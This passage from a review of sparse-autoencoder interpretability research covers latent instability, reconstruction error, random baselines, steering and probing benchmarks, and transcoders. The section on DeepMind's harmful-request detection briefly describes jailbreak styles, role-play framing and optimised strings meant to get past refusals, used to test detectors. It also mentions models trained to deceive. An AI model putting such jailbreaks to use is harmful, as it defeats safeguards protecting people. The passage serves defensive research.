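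One test of completeness was to move latents one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and was now counting it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fired, the smallest autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the autoencoder that had the latent.

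Training larger autoencoders, as Bereska and Gavves wanted, would address missing latents, but larger autoencoders also merge things that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even if the network itself stores colour and shape separately.

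Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 latents, and it rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein split into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E, among others. Given only descriptions of the units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The units also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

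The units explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. The model may also really use a single "Einstein" feature that happens to resemble several others. The experiments are better evidence that the size of an autoencoder changes what its latents stand for, but they don't show which size is right. The paper was under review in 2024 and came out in February 2025. Nanda was a co-author, and some of the team had described the second autoencoder in an informal post in 2024. The 2024 reviewers could have known about the underlying worry, because Bricken and colleagues had predicted that the penalty would favour combinations, as had Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas in mid-2024.

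Even when an autoencoder's size is fixed, its latents depend on the random weights it starts training with, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported in May 2024 that its training runs were robust across two seeds, so the evidence available to the reviewers was reassuring. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reached a very different conclusion in January 2025, after all four texts had first appeared.

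Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of the small research model Pythia 160M, differed only in their random seed. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A matching algorithm paired each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this test. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared only 30%.

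The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it would fire. The other autoencoder had no similar latent. So a researcher who trains one autoencoder and reads all its labels will miss latents that a second run would have found.

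Paulo and Belrose could explain much of the difference from the earlier work. Previous studies of GPT-2, which found more than 90% of latents in common, had used smaller autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU and sparsity penalty. These are more stable than TopK, OpenAI's newer design, which keeps only the k strongest latents. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger autoencoders reduced it. The scaling up that Bereska and Gavves had called for would therefore leave different runs with fewer latents in common. The disagreement between runs also casts doubt on how much the uniqueness result they cited applies in practice. Even if the data has one best sparse description, the loss has many local minima, and different runs end up in different ones.

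Later work makes the instability look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run, across several models, layers and designs. The stable latents accounted for most of the ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each contributed little and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

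Features that differ between runs can still reflect something real about the model. In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs could recover the same low-dimensional space but disagree about the individual directions in it. Similarly, the circle of weekdays lies in a plane, and two runs could both find that plane but describe it with different directions, neither set of which would be the model's own.

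### What the reconstruction leaves out

Bereska and Gavves's "Comprehensive" rating is hard to defend unless the reconstruction error can be made small. The reviewers could have known that this error falls as autoencoders get larger but seems to level off above zero, because OpenAI's researchers reported it in June 2024. The makeup of the remaining error was unclear until Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined it in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2024).

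A linear function fitted to predict the error from the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar function explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. This regularity suggests that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some whole regions of activation space, rather than missing only scattered rare features.

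The part of the error that the linear function could not predict is harder to remove by scaling the autoencoder. In middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, provided that the number active at once stayed the same. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part alone and got worse reconstructions and less readable latents, so it probably contains few features that a larger autoencoder would find. Yet when they ran the model on reconstructed activations, this part of the error harmed the predictions in proportion to its size.

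They tried two remedies. Searching for better latent strengths for each input, instead of relying on the encoder, reduced this part of the error very slightly. Using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers helped more. Their suggestion that the rest would persist in much larger autoencoders is an extrapolation, although the trend held over several orders of magnitude.

Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder has found a model's own features either, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues showed in February 2026 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested four recent designs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. On a dataset where every feature was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for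 example, recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic dataset, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations reasonably well from the wrong features, which contradicts Rai and colleagues' view that a lower reconstruction loss is a sign of faithfulness. The bias toward common features also fits Templeton and colleagues' earlier observation that autoencoders tend to miss rare concepts.

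### Readable latents from random networks

Much of the early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders came from how readable their latents were. If readable latents come from what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing shouldn't produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in a paper first posted in January, too late for any of the 2024 versions. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that the model's input had no consistent meaning.

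For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge where in a text each latent had fired. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the control's scores. This is probably because text already has a sparse structure, with most words and topics absent from most passages, and random weights can preserve that structure. Data made of many sparse features squeezed into fewer dimensions keeps that form when multiplied by a random matrix.

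Zhong and Andreas found surprising abilities in transformers whose weights stayed random except for the token vectors. They presented the paper, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, at NeurIPS on 11 December 2024.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between random and trained models that the scores missed. In random models, latents tended to respond to a single token or a handful of tokens. In trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract concepts. The first version of the paper still concluded that sparse autoencoders may give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes the narrower claim that high average readability scores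 are not enough to show that autoencoders capture something extra from trained models. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders capture nothing extra.

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the autoencoder instead. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B as usual, but fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These baselines did almost as well as normal autoencoders on the standard tests.

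| Test | Partly random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders when the decoder directions could move during training. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder could have learned a good deal. The results still show that the standard tests are poor at separating a normal autoencoder from a heavily restricted one.

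### What newer designs fixed, and why latents can be useful without being unique

Newer designs dealt best with shrinkage, the problem that Bereska and Gavves had described most clearly. TopK does not penalise the strength of the latents, so training does not push it below the correct value. JumpReLU, another design from 2024, penalises the number of active latents instead of their strength. Both improved reconstruction. But TopK's latents differ more between seeds, and TopK also shows absorption, because firing one latent for "short" uses up less of its limit on active latents than firing two.

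Chanin and colleagues hoped that methods with a built-in hierarchy might help with absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025, have one. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, these autoencoders recovered slightly more medium-frequency features than the other designs but missed some of the most common ones, and overall they did no better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. That data didn't test absorption, because its features occurred independently. In 2024, Marks and colleagues had addressed instability by training two TopK autoencoders with different seeds and forcing them to agree, which improved the autoencoders. These improvements don't establish that the resulting latents are the ones the model uses.

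Many researchers replied that sparse autoencoders should not be judged by whether they find a model's own features. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating an autoencoder's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advised trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A division can be useful without being the only correct one. For finding blue squares, one "blue square" latent is more useful than separate latents for blue and square, whichever the model uses. To steer a model, a researcher needs a direction that has the right effect, even if another training run would not have found it.

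The reply works less well for other purposes. A latent used as a detector has to fire whenever the concept is present, so absorption is a practical defect as well as a theoretical one. Enumerative safety needs a complete list of a model's features, though not necessarily a unique one. A list that misses rare features, changes with the seed and leaves out part of the activation can't support a claim that a model will never do something. Researchers who gave up on finding the model's own features could still defend sparse autoencoders as tools, but they had to show that the tools worked better than the alternatives.

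## The 2025 tests against simpler methods

In July 2024, Nanda suggested that sparse autoencoders should have to beat existing methods in a fair comparison on real tasks. Between January and March 2025, three teams published such comparisons, and simpler methods did better in all three. A group based mainly at Stanford University tested detection and steering. Researchers at MIT, with Nanda as senior author, trained probes on 113 datasets. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests. Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the MIT and DeepMind studies, so the two studies are not fully independent. But both researchers had helped develop sparse autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

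### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and steering the model towards them. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and, for each concept, had a language model write passages with and without it. They tested every method at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

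In the detection test, a method gives each passage a score for the concept. The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers push it to bring in the concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

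score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 2 and 1 is 1.5, while that of 2, 2 and 0 is 0. It is a sensible choice for scoring steering because a push that is too weak leaves the concept out of the text, and one that is too strong turns the text into nonsense. Wu and colleagues therefore tried several strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

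The simplest method that used activations was difference-in-means, which makes a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling the model being steered to include the concept.

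| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
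| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Sparse autoencoders did badly on both tests, but for different reasons. In detection, most of the shortfall came from the latents' published labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled passages to pick the best latent for each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to difference-in-means's score, but picking latents this way gives up the autoencoder's main advantage of not needing labelled data.

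Choosing better latents did not improve steering. Sparse autoencoders still beat linear probes, which had the worst steering score in the table despite being almost the best detectors. Evidently, a direction that is good for recognising a concept need not be good for producing it. Difference-in-means was only somewhat better than sparse autoencoders, while prompting and fine-tuning did much better than all three. A newcomer would have been right to follow Nanda's advice not to bother with a sparse autoencoder for steering.

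The comparison favoured sparse autoencoders in one respect, because every concept came from the label of an existing latent. But if the label was wrong, the benchmark tested the latent on a concept it had never represented. Wu and colleagues cautioned that poor labels may have held the autoencoders back. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but we learn little about a model's internals from that advantage. This matters to a researcher who steers a model to find out what a latent does, but not to someone who only wants text about baseball.

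### Choosing latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025) that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They distinguished latents that reflect what is in the input from latents that affect what the model writes, and scored each latent on both. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, most latents scored well on one or neither.

The output score measures how much turning up a latent raises the rank and probability of the tokens its decoder direction should promote. A baseball latent scores high if turning it up makes "pitcher" and "inning" more likely, and about zero if it fires on articles about baseball but leaves the next word unchanged. Labelled passages test only how a latent responds to input, which would explain why they helped with detection in AxBench but not with steering.

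Arad and colleagues nearly tripled the steering score of sparse autoencoders on AxBench by discarding latents with low output scores. At layer 31, the remaining latents beat every other method that works on activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. But tripling the original score on Gemma 2 9B would give about 0.5, while prompting scored 1.07 on that model.

Filtering raises the average partly by leaving out the hard cases, because it drops some latents along with the concepts they stand for. The filtered average is fine for judging whether sparse autoencoders contain good steering directions, but it's little use to someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept and finds that its latent was dropped.

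Later tests gave different results on how much the output score helps. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared the output score with their own measure of how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token. For example, if turning up a latent raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.5 to 0.8, the negative logarithm of that probability falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a change of −0.47. They looked for latents with large changes in either direction.

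| How latents were chosen | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both measures helped on all three models. The new measure's scores may be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues sorted latents into tiers, tested how well each tier steered, and kept the best tier for each autoencoder. All the scores are still well below those AxBench reported for LoRA or prompting, though AxBench used different concepts.

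*From Input to Output* (2026) reports less favourable results for the output score. It describes a filter in which a language model considers what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output, then judges whether it is likely to steer well. On 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, this filter did 23.2% better than no filter, averaged over different shares of concepts retained, and 30.5% better than the output score. These figures imply that the output score did slightly worse than no filter. The unfiltered score was only 0.140, so a 23.2% gain is small in absolute terms.

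Wang and colleagues also asked whether autoencoders with more readable latents steer better. They scored readability with a language model, much as Bricken and colleagues had, then compared the autoencoders in pairs using Kendall's rank correlation. This is 1 if the more readable autoencoder always steers better, 0 if readability makes no difference and −1 if the more readable one always steers worse.

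The correlation between an autoencoder's readability and its usefulness for steering was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable of two autoencoders was better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active latents. After Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence, the overall correlation fell to 0.08, which they could not distinguish from zero. Readability is therefore a weak guide to which autoencoder to use for steering, and close to useless once a researcher has a more direct test.

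The most favourable re-test is by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the published labels were the main problem and replaced them with topic tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their own posts. They measured how well each latent's firing matched each tag. They kept only the small share of latents with the highest output scores, and from these took the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each of eleven forums. They also chose the steering strength separately for each pair. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

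This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested, and that their labels can be accurate. It is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen used tags for which the autoencoder had a good latent, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the published labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might also have scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with latents in products, and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model.

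They found that removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, so if the labels are accurate, a separate test of a latent's effect may add little. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the latents whose firing best matches a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resemble that of a linear probe work about as well, so the paper recommends including these related, split-off latents. But following this advice requires training a probe before using the autoencoder.

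The simpler methods have also improved with tuning. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a small LoRA scored 0.914 on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B. AxBench had reported a LoRA score of about 0.64 for that model in January 2025. The set-ups differ, but a sparse autoencoder that matches the earlier score may not match a well-tuned LoRA.

### Probes on 113 datasets

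The MIT study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025), covers detection in much more depth. It collects 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows logically from another. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

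An ordinary probe uses the whole activation at the last token of the text. To build a sparse autoencoder probe, Kantamneni and colleagues ran that activation through the encoder, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. They hoped that a few meaningful latents would work better than thousands of raw activation values, especially when the training data was poor. With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe can find a good direction without this help, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error puts the sparse autoencoder probe at a disadvantage.

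They created four kinds of difficulty:

- scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024;
- class imbalance, with "yes" examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data;
- noisy labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random;
- shifted data, where the test examples differ from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language.

Researchers can easily make a new method look good in such a study by trying many versions and reporting whichever does best on the test set, because some versions will do well by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five standard methods, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on separate validation data and then uses it on the test data. The researchers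 repeated the procedure with sparse autoencoder probes added to the quiver. The difference in test scores measures how much the practitioner gains from having them.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score on new examples fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, the practitioner chose one on up to 40 datasets, but the average score didn't improve meaningfully.

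The quiver method doesn't work when the validation data is misleading, as with noisy labels or shifted data. In these cases, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe had no advantage with noisy labels, and it often did worse on the eight datasets with shifted data.

In the "living room" dataset, one latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the text used to interpret the latent but misleading for other text. Feature absorption creates a similar problem, because a label doesn't show when the latent stays off.

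Removing irrelevant latents helped only a little. The researchers asked a language model to rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then kept only the top-ranked one. This raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

They also tested eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better with plenty of data, but the trend was not statistically significant. Much of the research in that period had tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. It succeeded, and the reviews treated this as progress, but the improvement did little for probing.

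### Early gains that vanished

At several points in the study, sparse autoencoders seemed to have an advantage until Kantamneni and colleagues improved the alternatives. The clearest example concerns information spread over a whole text. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset. Both kinds of probe used the highest value that each latent or activation entry reached anywhere in the text. Taking the maximum makes sense for latents, since a strong activation anywhere suggests that the concept is present, but it makes much less sense for raw activations, whose individual entries usually have no meaning of their own.

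Kantamneni and colleagues tried this approach on 60 of their datasets. Sparse autoencoder probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Their share of wins rose to 19.6% when they took the maximum over all tokens while the baselines still used only the last one. The researchers then gave the baselines a probe that reads the whole text, learning one direction to weight each token and another to detect the concept, and the autoencoder probes' share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain had come from comparing a method that reads the whole text with one that reads only the last token.

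Sparse autoencoders also seemed good at finding faults in datasets. One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a latent that fired on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels. The researchers estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong, taking the majority vote of three language models as the truth. But an ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, which contains text by people and by ChatGPT, the most informative latents included one that fired on full stops. The AI text tended to end in a full stop, while the human text tended to end in a space. The researchers found the same flaw by applying an ordinary probe to other text and looking at where it scored highest.

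Latents kept some of their advantage. On the grammar sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, although all the methods did about equally well overall. Latents also come with ready-made descriptions and can separate several flaws that a single probe would mix together. These features are useful, but they are much less than the reviews had led newcomers to expect.

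Kantamneni and colleagues called the study a single data point and did not reject sparse autoencoders as a whole. They noted that someone might still find a better way to build probes from latents, and asked researchers to put as much effort into the baselines as into such methods. The choice of layer may also have affected the results, because they used the same layer of Gemma for every dataset. An ordinary probe can make up for a poor layer by combining many weak signals. A probe limited to 16 latents can't do this as well.

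### Harmful requests and Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported their results on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests even when they included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. They expected sparse autoencoders to do best on unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, but they thought a probe that used only a few autoencoder latents would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence.

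The training set had 4,046 examples and used four jailbreaks. One told the model to play a character in a television show, and another added a string that an algorithm had optimised to get past refusals. The training set also included harmless requests disguised as harmful ones, such as a question about how many words a dangerous-looking text contained. The final test had 3,850 examples from different datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new disguises. All the probes read the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version.

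The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

They suspected that the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which had been trained on ordinary text, had too little chat in their training data. Further training on conversations closed about half of the gap. The best single latent then performed nearly as well as the ordinary probe in some cases, and probes with five or more latents usually trailed it only slightly.

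They also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's copy of each activation instead of the original. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar data. On the unfamiliar examples, it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and by 0.039 after further training of the autoencoders. The ordinary probe scored almost 1 on those examples, ranking fewer than one pair in 1,000 the wrong way round. The probe trained on the original autoencoders' copies got about one pair in 20 wrong. The autoencoders had discarded some of the information that the probes needed for the unfamiliar examples.

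One of the autoencoder's latents exposed a flaw in the team's data. Early on, a latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless data contained questions, while all the harmful examples were commands. The team corrected this and similar formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the autoencoder, the ordinary probe might have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on unfamiliar data. The team thought they might have found the patterns another way, as Kantamneni and colleagues had.

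In April 2024, the month Bereska and Gavves posted their review, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic research on them. Eleven months later, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They planned to study differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

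They said the result on harmful requests would not have been enough on its own to justify the decision. They also cited AxBench, the MIT study and earlier work in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Clear successes were rare and tended to involve simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). They argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it beats simpler methods.

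They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and thought others should keep working on the method's flaws. But they doubted that sparse autoencoders, or related methods such as transcoders, would transform interpretability any time soon, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Bereska and Gavves had told newcomers that scaling sparse autoencoders was critical. Within a year, one of the teams most committed to that work had decided that its time was better spent elsewhere.

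### What a test with labels leaves out

All three studies started with a concept that a person had chosen or described, which favours a probe. Training a linear probe searches every direction in activation space for the one that best separates the labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without the labels, and a sparse probe can use only a few of them. With enough good training data, an ordinary probe should therefore do better on examples like those it was trained on, however good the autoencoder is.

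Even if an autoencoder found all of a model's features, a probe on some of its latents could do much worse than a probe on the whole activation. Suppose a model has 100 independent, normally distributed features, the autoencoder has found them all, and people call a request harmful when the sum of all 100 is above average. A probe on 20 latents will label only about 65% of requests correctly, while a probe on the whole activation can label them all correctly. The autoencoder would have described the model correctly, but the concept people use would not be one of the model's features.

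One commenter on DeepMind's post made a similar point by supposing that the model tracks "schmarmful" intent, a concept that differs slightly from the human concept of harm but nearly always agrees with it. A probe trained on human labels finds the human concept, but the schmarmful one may be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of human labels.

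Smith and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's features. The autoencoder may also have learned those features badly, missed some of them, or represented accidental patterns as clearly as real ones. Better training could fix only some of these problems, and the team could not tell from the experiment which of them caused the result. The result is still more damaging than it would have been on familiar data, because the team had expected sparse autoencoders to win on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Looking back, though, they were no longer sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe there.

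None of the three studies tested whether sparse autoencoders can find important concepts that nobody thought to look for. The studies therefore don't contradict Rai and colleagues' advice to use probes for known concepts and sparse autoencoders for unknown ones, but only the advice about probes has strong support. The grammar labels and the question marks are small examples of discovery, and they revealed facts about datasets rather than about models. A fair test of discovery would need a model whose important features the testers already know, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues suggested models trained on board games.

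Sam Marks, whose experiment on gender bias Nanda had listed as the nearest thing to a practical success, replied to the DeepMind post that he put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems nobody had anticipated. He thought more of it lay in cases where researchers know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to find data that separates a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it thinks a person will believe. Without such data, nobody can train the kind of probe that did best in these comparisons. His own experiment had used latents to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without any examples labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that simply deleting certain words from the text had since worked well on the same task.

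## Transcoders and attribution graphs

The comparisons of early 2025 tested sparse autoencoders as detectors and steering tools. They did not test whether latents help explain how a model arrives at an answer, a use that Bereska and Gavves had found particularly promising. Researchers who wanted such explanations were turning to transcoders, which Bereska and Gavves had covered in one sentence. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had studied the method in detail in June 2024, a month before Rai and colleagues posted their review.

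### From copying an activation to imitating a layer

Whereas a sparse autoencoder copies an activation, a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP layer and tries to return what comes out. The two have the same parts, and their losses differ in one place:

sparse autoencoder loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

transcoder loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

In the second line, x is the layer's input, MLP(x) is its real output, TC(x) is the transcoder's approximation of that output, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the strengths of the transcoder's latents.

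The change matters when a researcher wants to know how a latent before an MLP layer affects one after it. Suppose the earlier latent comes from an autoencoder and represents Polish surnames. Activation patching can show that it activates the later latent in one particular sentence. But as Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out, she can't tell from this whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

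The neurons in between are the obstacle. Suppose a neuron's output is ReLU(p + q − 1.5), where p and q are the strengths of two latents before the layer. If p is 1 and q is 0, the neuron is off, and a small increase in p changes nothing. If q is also 1, the output is 0.5, and any increase in p raises it by the same amount. The effect of p on anything after the neuron therefore depends on q. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and an autoencoder's latents usually involve many of them at once.

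A transcoder does the layer's work with its own latents, so there are no neurons left to trace through. Each latent has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the model's running total. Latents in later layers take their input from the same total. The direct contribution of latent i to a later latent j is

contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

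The strength zᵢ changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product is fixed after training. If the dot product is 0.5, the first latent adds 2 to the later latent's input when the first fires at 4, and 0.5 when it fires at 1. Whether the later latent fires also depends on its other inputs.

Information also moves between tokens, through attention heads. A head copies a linear function of the earlier token's activation, multiplied by how strongly the head attends to that token. Dunefsky and colleagues took the attention values from the original model's run and traced contributions through the rest. Their method therefore doesn't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, a gap that became more important later.

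"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" tested its method by trying to infer what some latents in GPT-2 Small responded to without looking at any text on which they fired. One latent received contributions from latents for semicolons at the current token, years one token earlier, surnames two tokens earlier and an opening bracket further back. The researchers guessed that it fired on semicolons inside academic citations, and the passages that activated it most contained citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence than a label written after reading the passages, because the passages could have shown the guess to be wrong.

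Dunefsky and colleagues also re-examined a circuit that other researchers had studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 37. They kept only a few latents or a few neurons in an important layer and measured how well the model still did the task. With fewer than 24 kept, latents did better than neurons, so they gave a simpler description of the circuit. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply because it promoted all years about equally, and the full transcoder did not quite match the original layer.

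### Whether transcoders beat sparse autoencoders

On the usual measures, Dunefsky and colleagues claimed only that transcoders were at least as good as sparse autoencoders. In one blind test, raters found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 random autoencoder latents. Transcoders also balanced sparsity against accuracy as well as autoencoders or better in three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders.

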